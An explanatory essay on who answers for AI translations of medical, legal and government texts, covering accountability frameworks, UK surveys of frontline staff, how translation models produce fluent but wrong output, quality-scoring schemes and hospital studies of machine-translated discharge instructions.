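# Accountability and Transparency of AI Translation in Medical, Legal and Government Texts

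## Who has to answer for an AI translation

AI translation is done by software, without a human translator. Hospitals, courts and public offices use it for letters, leaflets, forms, evidence and web pages. Millions of people rely on such software, some of them where no professional translator or interpreter is realistically available, according to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025).

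Two kinds of software produce AI translations. Neural machine translation (NMT) uses a neural network that its developers train specifically to translate, as in the classic engines of DeepL and Microsoft Translator. A large language model (LLM), such as the models behind ChatGPT, generates text of any sort, including translations when a user asks for them. The recipient of a translation usually cannot tell which kind of software produced it, or whether a machine produced it at all.

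People use AI translation tools because they cannot read one of the two languages, so the person who issues a translation often cannot read it, and the person who receives it often cannot read the original. If the translation is wrong, it may be unclear who should have noticed the error and who owes the reader an explanation.

### A discharge sheet in Vietnamese

Suppose a doctor writes a discharge sheet in English for an elderly patient going home with a new medicine. The sheet gives the doses, warns the patient not to take a certain painkiller, and lists the symptoms that should bring the patient back to the emergency department. The family reads Vietnamese, so a nurse pastes the English into a translation tool, prints the result and hands it over. The tool has left out the "not" in the warning about the painkiller.

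The case is invented, but the practice is old. *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation* (Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan, 2020), a review of research on medical and legal uses, already discussed a study of using Google Translate for emergency department discharge instructions.

The doctor knows better than anyone what the English source text means and can rewrite it at will, but cannot read the Vietnamese target text. If the patient comes back ill, the doctor and the nurse will be the first to face questions.

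The translation system produces the Vietnamese wording. The provider, the company behind the system, can retrain or replace the model but does not know this sheet exists. The hospital is the deployer, the institution that uses the system, and can change the tool, the rules for using it, or the staffing of the ward.

A reviewer comes next, if the hospital has arranged for one. Ideally the reviewer is a qualified human translator with proven command of both languages and the medical terminology. The reviewer can read both texts and change the translation, and may be the only person in the chain who can do both. Correcting an AI translation against its source is called post-editing. If the reviewer or a translation firm then signs a statement that the result is accurate, the hospital has a certified translation. The signature is valuable because it identifies someone who will answer for the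 text. It reveals little about how the translation was made, since a certified translation may well have begun as AI output.

The family can read the Vietnamese and perhaps some of the English. They cannot correct the sheet, but they can ring the ward if something seems odd. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning may not seem odd. Without the reviewer, nobody compares the two texts, and the family acts on translated instructions that no one at the hospital has read.

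### Accountability between an actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposed a definition of accountability in 2007 that fits this situation well. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A translation system cannot be an actor in this sense because it has no duty to anybody and faces no consequences, even though an LLM will generate a reason for its wording when asked. The actors here are the nurse, the doctor, the hospital, the provider and any reviewer. The possible forums are the family with a complaint, the hospital's own safety investigators, a professional regulator and a court. What each forum can legally demand is a separate matter. All of them depend on somebody noticing the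 error and on the family knowing that there is someone to ask.

With so many contributors, a forum may struggle to find one who answers for the whole, a difficulty Bovens discussed as the problem of many hands. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, or it can pick out individuals according to the part each played. For the discharge sheet, these approaches raise different questions. The nurse might reasonably explain that the shift was ending, no interpreter was free and the tool had seemed to work before. The hospital would have to explain why it let medical instructions go out in a language that nobody on the ward could read.

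In the book *Translate*, Lucas Nunes Vieira (2026), a translation researcher at the University of Bristol, argues mostly for institutional responsibility. Vieira grants that individual malpractice occurs and that institutions should deal with it. But an employer fails in its own duty, Vieira argues, if it never discusses AI translation with its staff and then holds them individually responsible for misusing it. This seems right, but it leaves open how much professionals should work out for themselves, since some limits, such as a nurse's inability to read Vietnamese, are obvious without training.

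### Transparency about the translation, the system and the process

A forum needs information before it can judge. Transparency about *this translation* covers whether software produced the sheet the family received, whether the English original comes with it, and whether any passage is doubtful. Transparency about *the system* covers the tool, including which model it runs, how well that model handles medical Vietnamese, and what the provider does with the patient details the nurse typed in. Transparency about *the process* covers who chose the tool, who compared the texts, what they corrected, and who released the sheet.

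One kind of information can't make up for a lack of another. A hospital might know that its tool translates 95 sheets in 100 without a harmful error, without knowing whether a particular sheet is one of the other five. A log entry with a reviewer's name helps an investigator months later but is no use to a daughter sorting tablets at home, who would get more from a line in Vietnamese saying that software translated the sheet and giving the ward's telephone number.

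Vieira calls the use of AI translation "overt" when the people who receive the text can tell that a machine produced it, and "covert" when they cannot. In a conversation, people can usually see the tool because somebody is holding up a phone, but a translation on paper does not show how it was made. Labelling a translation can make it more transparent but leave its publisher less accountable. Vieira argues that when a public body warns in its website's terms of use that the translations may be wrong, it shifts responsibility onto readers who have no alternative but to take the risk.

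How much this matters depends on what the reader will do with the text. A text is high-stakes if an error in it could harm the reader's health, rights, money or safety, and such an error is a critical error. The term applies better to uses of a text than to whole genres. One discharge sheet, for example, may contain both a line about parking and a line about doses, but only an error in the second could put the patient back in hospital. The stakes also rise when the reader cannot easily ask what a sentence means, or when the text stays in use after people have forgotten where it came from. A mistranslated entry in a medical record can influence treatment for years. Vieira includes features like these among the factors that should decide whether a text needs professional checking.

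### What frontline workers in the UK do

The best evidence on how often public service staff are in the nurse's position comes from the UK. In *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, Vieira (2024) surveyed people who worked in health and social care, legal services, the emergency services and the police. The survey defined AI translation to include both chatbots and dedicated tools such as Google Translate, and it focused on unedited output. Vieira recruited participants from February to April 2024 through Prolific, a database of people who take part in online research for a small payment.

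A screening questionnaire drew 2,520 valid responses, over 80% of them from health and social care. Vieira counted 829 of these respondents, or 33%, as having used AI translation at work. That figure is, if anything, low for this sample, because 998 people (about 40%) reported such use at the screening stage, and Vieira counted only those who then gave valid answers to a longer questionnaire. He excluded 76 people because their answers left it unclear whether they had understood the topic, and some of them seemed to mean human interpreters reached through an app. However, the respondents came from a paid online panel, which probably over-represents people at ease with technology, so 33% is not a national rate. The survey also left out education and government administration.

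| Among the 829 users of AI translation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used it for frontline tasks or public-facing information | 78% |
| Typically made the decision to use it themselves | 68% |
| Used an openly available tool in a browser | 77% |
| Used a personal device | 58% |
| Used a specialised, non-public tool from their employer | 9% |
| Had workplace training that never mentioned AI translation | 72% |
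| Had never received any workplace training | 8% |
| Felt at least somewhat confident of overcoming language barriers with it | 89% |

Although 81% of users agreed that the tools had worked well for their purposes, most could not have recognised a mistake. English to Polish was the most common direction of translation, but 93% of users had English as their first language, and the foreign languages they knew were mainly French, Spanish and German. The 81% figure is good evidence that the tools kept conversations going, but not that the translations were correct.

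Most of this use was spoken, and 56% had used a tool to talk to someone in the same room. Only 15% had used one to publish or distribute information, which is closer to the discharge sheet. Almost all users (96%) had used Google Translate, while 10% had asked a chatbot such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT was little more than a year old then, so these shares have probably changed.

Another 15% reported that their employer recommended AI translation. This surprised Vieira, because National Health Service (NHS) guidance for primary care advises against it and some NHS trusts had said in reply to freedom-of-information requests that they did not use it. The workers may have meant what colleagues usually do rather than an official instruction, and there is no evidence that they worked for those trusts. But a freedom-of-information request is a forum's question in Bovens's sense, and a trust cannot answer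 it reliably if it does not know whether staff use AI translation on their own phones.

Respondents quoted in Vieira's book sometimes used machine translation for serious content. A pharmacist used a translation tool to take drug histories and to counsel patients on their medication. A pharmacy technician used one to give dosing information to a patient who had just had an operation. Others translated consent forms. A trainee clinical psychologist, a native English speaker with some French, translated letters to patients by machine and often needed the tool for Vietnamese and Polish. A minority had speakers of the language check the output.

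Vieira found no case in these data where a mistranslation directly caused a death or comparable harm. This is weak reassurance, because workers who cannot read the translation will seldom learn that a patient misunderstood it.

People who rely on an AI translation sometimes learn by accident that it was wrong. Vieira's *AI Translation in Critical Services* includes a response to a 2019 UK survey from a mental health advocate who had used Google Translate to explain to patients detained under the Mental Health Act their rights, which include the right to appeal against detention. An interpreter later told the advocate that the written information was "almost unintelligible". When Vieira tested a passage about the Act in late 2024, Google Translate turned "to section you", the British expression for detaining someone under it, into the Portuguese for "to dry you". GPT-4, an LLM, came much closer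 with a phrase for involuntary admission to hospital, although Brazilian law distinguishes admissions requested by a relative from those ordered by a judge. Newer models may well translate the word correctly, but the advocate would still have no way to check the translation without the interpreter.

### Silence at work

In November and December 2024 Vieira also interviewed 18 UK social workers, 15 of whom had used AI translation in their work. They knew the topic before they volunteered, so this proportion is a poor estimate of use among social workers generally. Most used the tools only to arrange visits or while waiting for an interpreter, and avoided them in formal assessments, often because they were thinking about a possible court case. One, whom Vieira calls Megan, changed how she worked for this reason. She explained that a judge will always ask how she told the family what was going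 to happen, and if she answers that she used Google Translate, the family can easily say they did not understand.

A colleague in another post had nevertheless used Google Translate during an age assessment at an airport because no human interpreter was available. This procedure determines whether a new arrival counts as a child. The colleague used the tool to collect basic details, and further assessment followed.

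The rules were vaguer outside the courts. A social worker in adult services described advice on AI translation as a "company whisper", and had recently messaged a colleague to ask whether a text she had already sent was acceptable. Vieira suggests that managers might prefer to keep the rules vague because a ban could hurt people who cannot wait for an interpreter, while open permission could make the managers answerable for mistranslations and data breaches.

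*Reaching multilingual communities* (Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez, 2026), a smaller survey of charities and councils, found a similar pattern in 45 valid responses from 41 organisations in the West Midlands of England. Only 5 of the 36 people who answered the question said their organisation had a translation policy, and only 2 of 34 had received any training in AI translation. In local government, 5 of 8 did not know whether a policy existed, and colleagues from the same organisation sometimes contradicted each other. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but 41 of the 45 respondents held management or other decision-making roles, so they could be expected to know. Local government staff were the most alert to the risks, yet their employers were hardly better organised than the others. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues conclude that where an organisation has no rules, responsibility for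 the quality of a translation passes to individual staff and finally to the people who read it, without anyone acknowledging it.

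## How a fluent translation comes to carry a serious error

The Vietnamese discharge sheet could lose its "not" and still read smoothly because of the way translation software builds a sentence.

### One token at a time

A translation system builds the target text from beginning to end in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes in the source text and the tokens produced so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually the most probable or one close to it, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it reaches a token that marks the end. The probability of the complete translation is

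`p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)`

Here `x` is the source text and `y` is the whole translation. `y_t` is the token at position `t`, and `y_<t` is all the tokens before it. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ denotes the product of the probabilities at all positions. With an LLM, `x` also includes the user's request, such as "translate this into Vietnamese", because an LLM translates by continuing a text that begins with the request.

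Every factor in the formula measures how likely a token is, based on patterns in the training data, and not whether the sentence is true or what could happen to somebody who acts on it. A likely translation is usually correct, since most of the translations in the training data are accurate, but it can be wrong when the source has more than one possible meaning.

Suppose an ear clinic writes "This letter is about your hearing", and a receptionist pastes only that sentence into a tool that translates into Spanish. Spanish has one word for the sense of hearing, *audición*, and another for a hearing in court, *audiencia*. If the training data contained more letters from courts than from ear clinics, the system might give *audiencia* a probability of 0.6 and *audición* 0.35, to use invented figures. If the other words contribute a factor of 0.5 in both cases, the wrong sentence has a probability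 of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the right one 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. A wrong translation in flawless Spanish can therefore be more probable than the right one. If the receptionist pasted the whole letter, words such as "ear" and "hearing aid" would probably lead the system to choose *audición*.

An early mistake also affects the words after it. If the translation of "Do not take ibuprofen" opens with the word for "take", then `y_<t` contains the start of an ordinary instruction, and "ibuprofen" is a likely continuation. Some systems may recover because they keep several possible openings. Some LLMs may recover because they generate reasoning or a draft before the final version, though the drafts come from the same kind of prediction.

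When a network has little training data in the target language, it has few examples linking that language's words to the source, and it can follow patterns from a better-documented language instead. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in material prepared for WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares systems every year. Seven models translated 3,277 documents in several versions each, and software picked the version with the best automatic score. Of the 198 selected versions that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Even for Armenian, which has its own alphabet, 13 were in Russian. These counts do not show how often any one model makes the mistake, because the automatic scores favoured the wrong-language versions. A Kazakh reader would recognise Russian immediately, but a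 British clerk who reads neither language might well send out a letter in the wrong one.

### Six kinds of error

The examples below are invented, except the last, which comes from a translation into Chinese. Tmall is a Chinese shopping site.

| Kind of error | Source text | Meaning of the translation | Could a reader notice from the target text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Take one tablet daily with food. | Take one tablet daily. | No |
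| Wrong sense of a word | This letter is about your hearing. | This letter is about your court hearing. | Only if the rest of the letter makes it odd |
| Lost negation | Do not take ibuprofen. | Take ibuprofen. | Only if another line, or the reader's own knowledge, contradicts it |
| Changed number or date | Reply by 3 June. | Reply by 8 June. | Only if the date is impossible or appears correctly elsewhere |
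| Wrong reference across sentences | The witness gave her name. Then she left. | The witness gave her name. Then he left. | Sometimes, because an extra person seems to appear |
| Invented text | I got a Sky Q Mini Box. | I bought a Sky Q Mini Box on Tmall. | Not if the detail is plausible |

Readers can spot other failures without seeing the source text, so they are unlikely to act on them. A model may return the text untranslated, switch to another language or repeat itself. In one case, a model translated a hotel description correctly and then produced the same Chinese character over and over.

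According to research reviewed in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, poor fluency lowers readers' trust more than inaccuracy does, although inaccuracy can be more misleading for people who act on what they read. A family might therefore doubt a correct but awkwardly worded discharge sheet and follow a fluent one that contains a wrong instruction.

The person who issues the translation can check numbers slightly more easily than the rest of the text. A doctor who reads no Vietnamese can still check that "500 mg" appears in both texts and that a list of six warnings still has six items. This takes a minute and would catch some omissions and changed doses, but it would miss a number written out as a word or a lost "not".

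Changed numbers and reversed meanings turn up in tests. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), AI agents played a negotiation game while small open models translated their messages. Over 75 games, there were 79 cases where a four-digit number, such as a year, did not match the source, and 46 where "disarmament" became "armament".

### How often models invent text

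Researchers call invented text a hallucination, but they define the term differently. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues) defines a hallucinated translation as one that contains information completely unrelated to the source, and an omission as leaving out some of what the source contains. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also counts untranslated text, output in the wrong language and repetition as hallucinations. A lost "not" is not a typical hallucination under either definition.

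Wu and colleagues at Tianjin University and Alibaba built a benchmark on which most models hallucinated in about 33% to 58% of cases. They chose test sentences that had already led LLMs to hallucinate, so these rates don't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary translation. Four LLMs each translated about 4 million English sentences, each paired with one of 11 widely used target languages, producing some 16 million translations. Three other LLMs checked the translations, and any in which at least two of them found a hallucination went to five professional linguists for review. The benchmark consists of the 5,435 hallucinations that remained, or about one in every 3,000 translations.

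Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the source sentences behind those failures. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the lowest failure rates, each between 33% and 34%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model from ByteDance, reached 84%, well outside the range usually given. These percentages apply only to sentences on which some model had already failed. In the unselected text, the rate peaked at about 0.24% for sources shorter than 50 characters, was lowest between 100 and 499 characters, and rose again in longer texts. Entries on forms and lines in medicines tables would often fall into the shortest group.

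The judges matched the linguists' labels in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of hallucination. But this check used only examples the judges had flagged, so it cannot show how many hallucinations they missed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also both judges and among the models being tested.

The benchmark leaves out languages with little training data, where the problem used to be far worse. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reported hallucination rates well above 10% for some language directions, mainly in low-resource languages and when translating out of English. The systems have changed greatly since then, so those rates are now mostly of historical interest.

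### Why ten slips can outweigh a lost "not"

Reviewers have to turn errors into numbers to compare translations. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional translator marks each error in the target text and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. WMT uses two severities, minor and major. Under the weights that Google researchers proposed in 2021, now usual in this kind of evaluation, a minor error adds 1 point to the score and a major error adds 5. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a passage that is not a translation at all adds 25. A lower score is better.

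A discharge sheet might have two Vietnamese translations. One has ten minor slips, such as awkward word order and an inconsistent name for the ward. The other reads perfectly but omits the "not" from the warning about the painkiller.

- Version A: 10 minor errors × 1 point = 10 points
- Version B: 1 major error × 5 points = 5 points

Version B gets the better score, although it could put the patient back in hospital. The general MQM framework also has a third severity level, critical, which usually carries a 25-point penalty. Version B would then score below version A, as it should, provided the reviewer recognises the danger and labels the error critical. Even so, a harmless sheet with 26 minor errors would score worse than version B.

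Averaging makes the problem worse. If a hospital scores 100 sheets and one is missing a "not", the error adds 0.25 points to the average even at the critical weight. A hospital that uses MQM to decide which sheets to release should count critical errors separately and hold back any sheet that has one, whatever its total.

For most languages, WMT now uses a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as minor or major, without categories, and give the passage a score from 0 to 100. They can lower the score as much as they see fit for a lost "not", but the result depends more on personal judgement. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a newer scheme, RATE, with five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Separate scores would at least show where version B went wrong.

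### What the WMT evaluations found

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Human annotators evaluated the strongest ones for about half of the language pairs. The organisers looked for difficult texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, reaching the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. Translations by professionals reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them.

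| English into | Human translation | Best system | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Algharb |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

These average ESA scores are comparable only within a row, because each language had its own annotators. Outscoring the human translation also does not necessarily mean outscoring a sworn translation, since Kocmi and colleagues caution that the professionals' versions may not have gone through the same checks.

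Annotators marked an average of 0.2 major errors per passage of roughly 100 words in Japanese and 1.7 in Icelandic. These averages cover all the translations they assessed, including those from weaker systems. The choice of tool also mattered for Icelandic, where the second-best system scored 68.3, nine points below Gemini. The Maasai scores are hard to interpret. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, but the human translation also scored below 10, and annotators agreed less than for any other language where the organisers measured agreement.

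The annotators used MQM for Korean. The human translation lost an average of 1.9 points per passage, and the best system lost 2.5. The system's average could come from two or three minor errors in every passage or from one major error in every second passage, which would be very different results for a hospital.

Small gaps between scores mean little. For *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had other professional translators score some of the English to Japanese texts, viewing one to four translations at a time. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. Gemini scored 4.9 points higher than the human translation when annotators saw one version at a time and 1.9 points higher when they saw three, but in the official results the human translation scored 3.4 points higher. So it is unclear whether the best system of 2025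 matched a professional in Japanese. In a smaller trial, clearer instructions and a better interface raised the number of errors marked per passage from 2.8 to 3.5. Annotators had probably missed some errors under the old instructions, though they may also have become stricter.

More detailed annotation can separate systems that appear equal. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a sample from WMT's 2024 evaluation, in which the official scores had put seven of eight entries into a single group. The new annotation distinguished seven groups, although the small sample may partly explain why the official scores had separated so few. The paper also found that machine translations were more accurate than the human reference. This is stronger evidence of progress than a high overall score, which might partly reflect fluency.

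WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several translations together and to have people assess every system except obviously bad outliers. Kanojia and colleagues entered translations chosen automatically by software in the competition. Their entry ranked with the strongest systems where the software had chosen a leading commercial model's version, but fell as much as 17 points behind where it had chosen another model's. In the scoring guide by Zouhar and colleagues, 85 to 100 means that a text needs little or no proofreading, 65 to 80 means light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means that it is usable only after substantial revision. A 17-point gap can therefore be the difference between a text that is ready to use and one that needs correcting first.

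Hospitals and councils should be careful about applying these results to their own documents. The 2025 texts were news articles, stories, social media posts, speech transcripts, dialogues and school exercises. The organisers chose them partly because annotators could judge them without specialist knowledge, so medical and legal texts need separate tests. Vietnamese received only automatic scores that year, and the evaluation did not include Polish, the most common target language among the UK workers in Vieira's survey.

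### Can readers use the translation?

A more direct test is to check whether readers understand a translation correctly. Mohammed and colleagues did this with 360 short English texts, each about one person, such as an architect who thinks *her* day is going well and is happy to discuss *her* career. Four open models translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation.

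Readers counted correctly for 69% to 89% of the texts, depending on the model and the language. EuroLLM 22B had or tied for the highest automatic quality scores, but readers of its translations counted correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. Readers of translations by Gemma 3 12B, which scored slightly lower in two of the three languages, counted correctly 87% to 89% of the time. The readers were volunteers from the research group. The models were small, so leading commercial systems would probably do better.

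The kind of mistake matters more here than the exact rates. Sometimes the grammar was so confused that readers could not decide how many people the text described, but they could at least tell that something was wrong. With most of the models, however, readers who made a mistake usually counted two or more people, because a pronoun or noun had changed gender partway through and made the text seem to be about somebody else as well. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports from 2023 of a similar error, in which asylum applications failed after "I" became "we" in translation and made one applicant look like several.

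## How often translated medical instructions contain harmful errors

General evaluations such as WMT's tend to avoid specialist texts, so hospital researchers have run their own tests of medical instructions. They usually translate discharge sheets by machine and ask bilingual readers to score the results. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of these tests because it also scored professional translations of the same sheets in the same way.

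### Discharge sheets from a Seattle hospital

Martos and colleagues used 34 sheets that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The sheets ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. Most consisted of standard template phrases, and six were entirely free text. A translation firm and an AI tool each translated all 34 into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, the languages the hospital needed most after English.

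The tool was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, an NMT engine, so the results do not cover ChatGPT or other LLMs. The hospital had tried an LLM on two sheets per language, but its language staff preferred the NMT engine's translations and its informatics leaders feared that an LLM would invent text. The team also tried adapting the engine with the hospital's own translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). Microsoft did not offer this adaptation for Somali. Bilingual staff compared the adapted and standard versions without knowing which was which, and found an improvement only in Vietnamese. The main test therefore used the adapted engine for Vietnamese and the standard one for the other languages.

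The team divided the sheets into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two professional translators who had not produced the translations practised on six sets of instructions, then split the sections between them. The same person scored both the AI and the professional version of each section, so a grader's strictness applied to both. The graders were not told which version was which, though clumsy wording may have revealed the AI translations. They rated fluency, adequacy (whether the information was complete and accurate), meaning, and the severity of any errors, each from 1 to 5. When a grader was unsure of an error's clinical effect, two paediatricians decided.

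| Severity score | Expected effect | English source | What the translation said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | Check the position of the nasogastric tube before feeding | Check the position of the *test tube* |
| 2 | Impairs care | Expect changes in sensation after surgery | Expect changes in *poetry* |
| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist about limping | The word for "limping" is unintelligible |
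| 4 | Unclear effect | Call your doctor about lethargy | Call about *excessive sleeping* |
| 5 | No effect | Call the orthopaedic resident on call | "On call" is missing |

Scores of 1 to 3 count as "clinically impactful", which is a broad category. In one of the worst cases, the translation of an asthma plan left out the instruction to take rescue medicine when the child feels unwell. But if a word is unintelligible, the family can at least see that something is wrong and ring the hospital.

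| Share with a clinically impactful error | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, AI | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97.1% | 32.4% |

The engine did about as well as the professionals in Spanish, though its wording was less natural, and clearly worse on every measure in the other three languages. If the nurse in the invented case had used it for the Vietnamese discharge sheet, the sheet would have had roughly a four in five chance of containing at least one clinically impactful error. The Somali translations were close to useless, with an average severity score of 2.43, between "impairs care" and "delays care".

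Each language had its own graders, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The Somali graders may have been stricter than the Spanish ones, for example, but that cannot explain why they found serious errors in 92% of the AI sections and only 13% of the professional ones.

### From a section to a whole sheet

A family receives a whole sheet, and every additional section is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose that each section has the same probability `p` of a clinically impactful error, and that an error in one section makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. A sheet with `n` sections then contains at least one such error with probability

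`P = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

Here `(1 − p)^n` is the probability that all `n` sections are free of such errors. The 34 sheets had 148 sections, or about 4.35 each.

- Spanish, AI or professional: 1 − 0.93^4.35 ≈ 27% of sheets. The graders found 23.5% for AI and 11.8% for professionals.
- Chinese, AI: 1 − 0.48^4.35 ≈ 96% of sheets. The graders found 88.2%.
- Chinese, professional: 1 − 0.80^4.35 ≈ 62% of sheets. The graders found 58.8%.

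The real figures are probably lower because errors cluster in the same sheets. A translator who picks the wrong word for a feeding tube will tend to repeat it throughout the sheet, and a sheet with many abbreviations may have errors in every section. When more of the bad sections are in one sheet, more of the other sheets have none. Unequal length has a similar effect. The longest sheet must have had about 15 sections, and it counted as one bad sheet however many errors it contained.

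In Spanish, the AI and the professionals each produced ten bad sections. The AI's were spread over eight sheets and the professionals' over four, so the same error rate per section would have affected twice as many families. This may be due to chance, since with only 34 sheets a difference that large would arise randomly more than one time in five. But a hospital that sees only the error rate per section could miss such a difference.

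A hospital can also decide what risk it will accept and calculate the error rate it needs. For 99 in every 100 sheets of average length to be free of clinically impactful errors, such errors could appear in only about 0.23% of sections, or one in 430, if errors were independent. A small test can show that a tool is dangerous, but confirming a rate this low would take around 1,300 sections without a single such error, nearly nine times as many as Martos and colleagues scored in each language.

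### Errors by professional translators

The Seattle hospital had bought its professional translations from a firm in the usual way, but graders found clinically impactful errors in a fifth of the Chinese sections and in 20 of the 34 Chinese sheets.

Other tests have found serious errors by professionals too. A 2016 pilot study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, found a sentence in a professional's Spanish translation that could have had a negative effect on patients. HealthDay (2024) reported on a test of 20 standard paediatric instructions in which the rate of clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole was 8.3% for professionals, 23.3% for Google Translate and 33.3% for ChatGPT. The software rates are out of date, but that is no reason to dismiss the rate for professionals.

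Some of these human "errors" may be differences of opinion. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations of 20 real instructions from a children's hospital into six languages. Professional translations averaged only 3.6 out of 5 for overall quality in Armenian and 3.5 in Bengali. However, the raters agreed only moderately in every language except Armenian, even after training. A single grader's judgment that a word is wrong is therefore not always reliable, whether a person or a machine chose the word.

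An AI tool can therefore match a professional service without being perfect. Patients often would not get a professional translation anyway. Elaine Khoong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language (UCSF Action Research Center, *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*). She argues that the risk of a wrong machine translation should be compared with the risk of giving the patient instructions only in English.

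This argument is strong for Spanish, where serious errors are fairly rare, but much weaker for a language like Somali. A family may follow a Somali sheet that is readable but wrong, whereas they would know they needed help with an English sheet they couldn't read.

### Good results in Spanish, conflicting ones elsewhere

AI translation into Spanish has consistently done well in recent tests. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, translate 100 randomly chosen instructions that clinicians at a Boston emergency department had written as free text in the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer gave one translation a 3, low enough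 to trigger further review, because Claude had translated "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*. The team then accepted the term as one of several in normal use.

That leaves no unacceptable translation in 100. A tool that mistranslated 3% of sheets would still produce 100 sheets without a mistranslation about one time in twenty. The team had also refined the prompt on smaller batches beforehand, which a nurse would not do, and it had no professional translations for comparison. A smaller study by Ray and colleagues, which did have them, evaluated GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, on 20 sets of paediatric instructions in Spanish. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reports that they found its translations comparable to professional ones under a scheme similar to MQM.

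The evidence on Chinese translations is contradictory. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%, according to the review *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026). At most 6% of the instruction sets had the potential to harm a patient.

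At 90% accuracy per sentence, about 65% of ten-sentence sheets would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The harm figure of 6% is much lower because Kong and colleagues judged most inaccuracies to be harmless. It is still far below the 88% of Chinese sheets in Seattle that had a clinically impactful error.

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a conference presentation from May 2026, also reported good results in Chinese. The researchers randomly selected 53 real instructions, kept the spelling mistakes, and had them translated into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese by GPT-4o, Google Translate and professional medical interpreters. Other interpreters scored all 477 translations without knowing their source, and often mistook machine translations for professional ones. In Chinese, both tools were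 "non-inferior" on every measure, meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a limit the researchers had set in advance. In Spanish and Portuguese, they fell short only on fluency. The rate of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between machine and professional translations.

The limit was 0.5 points on a five-point scale, whereas Martos and colleagues allowed only 0.2. This difference does not explain the disagreement over Chinese, because the Azure engine trailed the professionals by 0.91 points on severity and would have failed under either limit. The choice of model does not fully explain it either, since GPT-4o passed in Chinese here, but Brewster and colleagues found that raters generally scored its Chinese below the professionals'. The human benchmark may matter as much as the software. Medical interpreters work mainly with speech, so their written translations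 might be easier to match than those of specialist translators. A hospital that needs a figure for Chinese would do better to test a sample of its own sheets than to choose between these studies.

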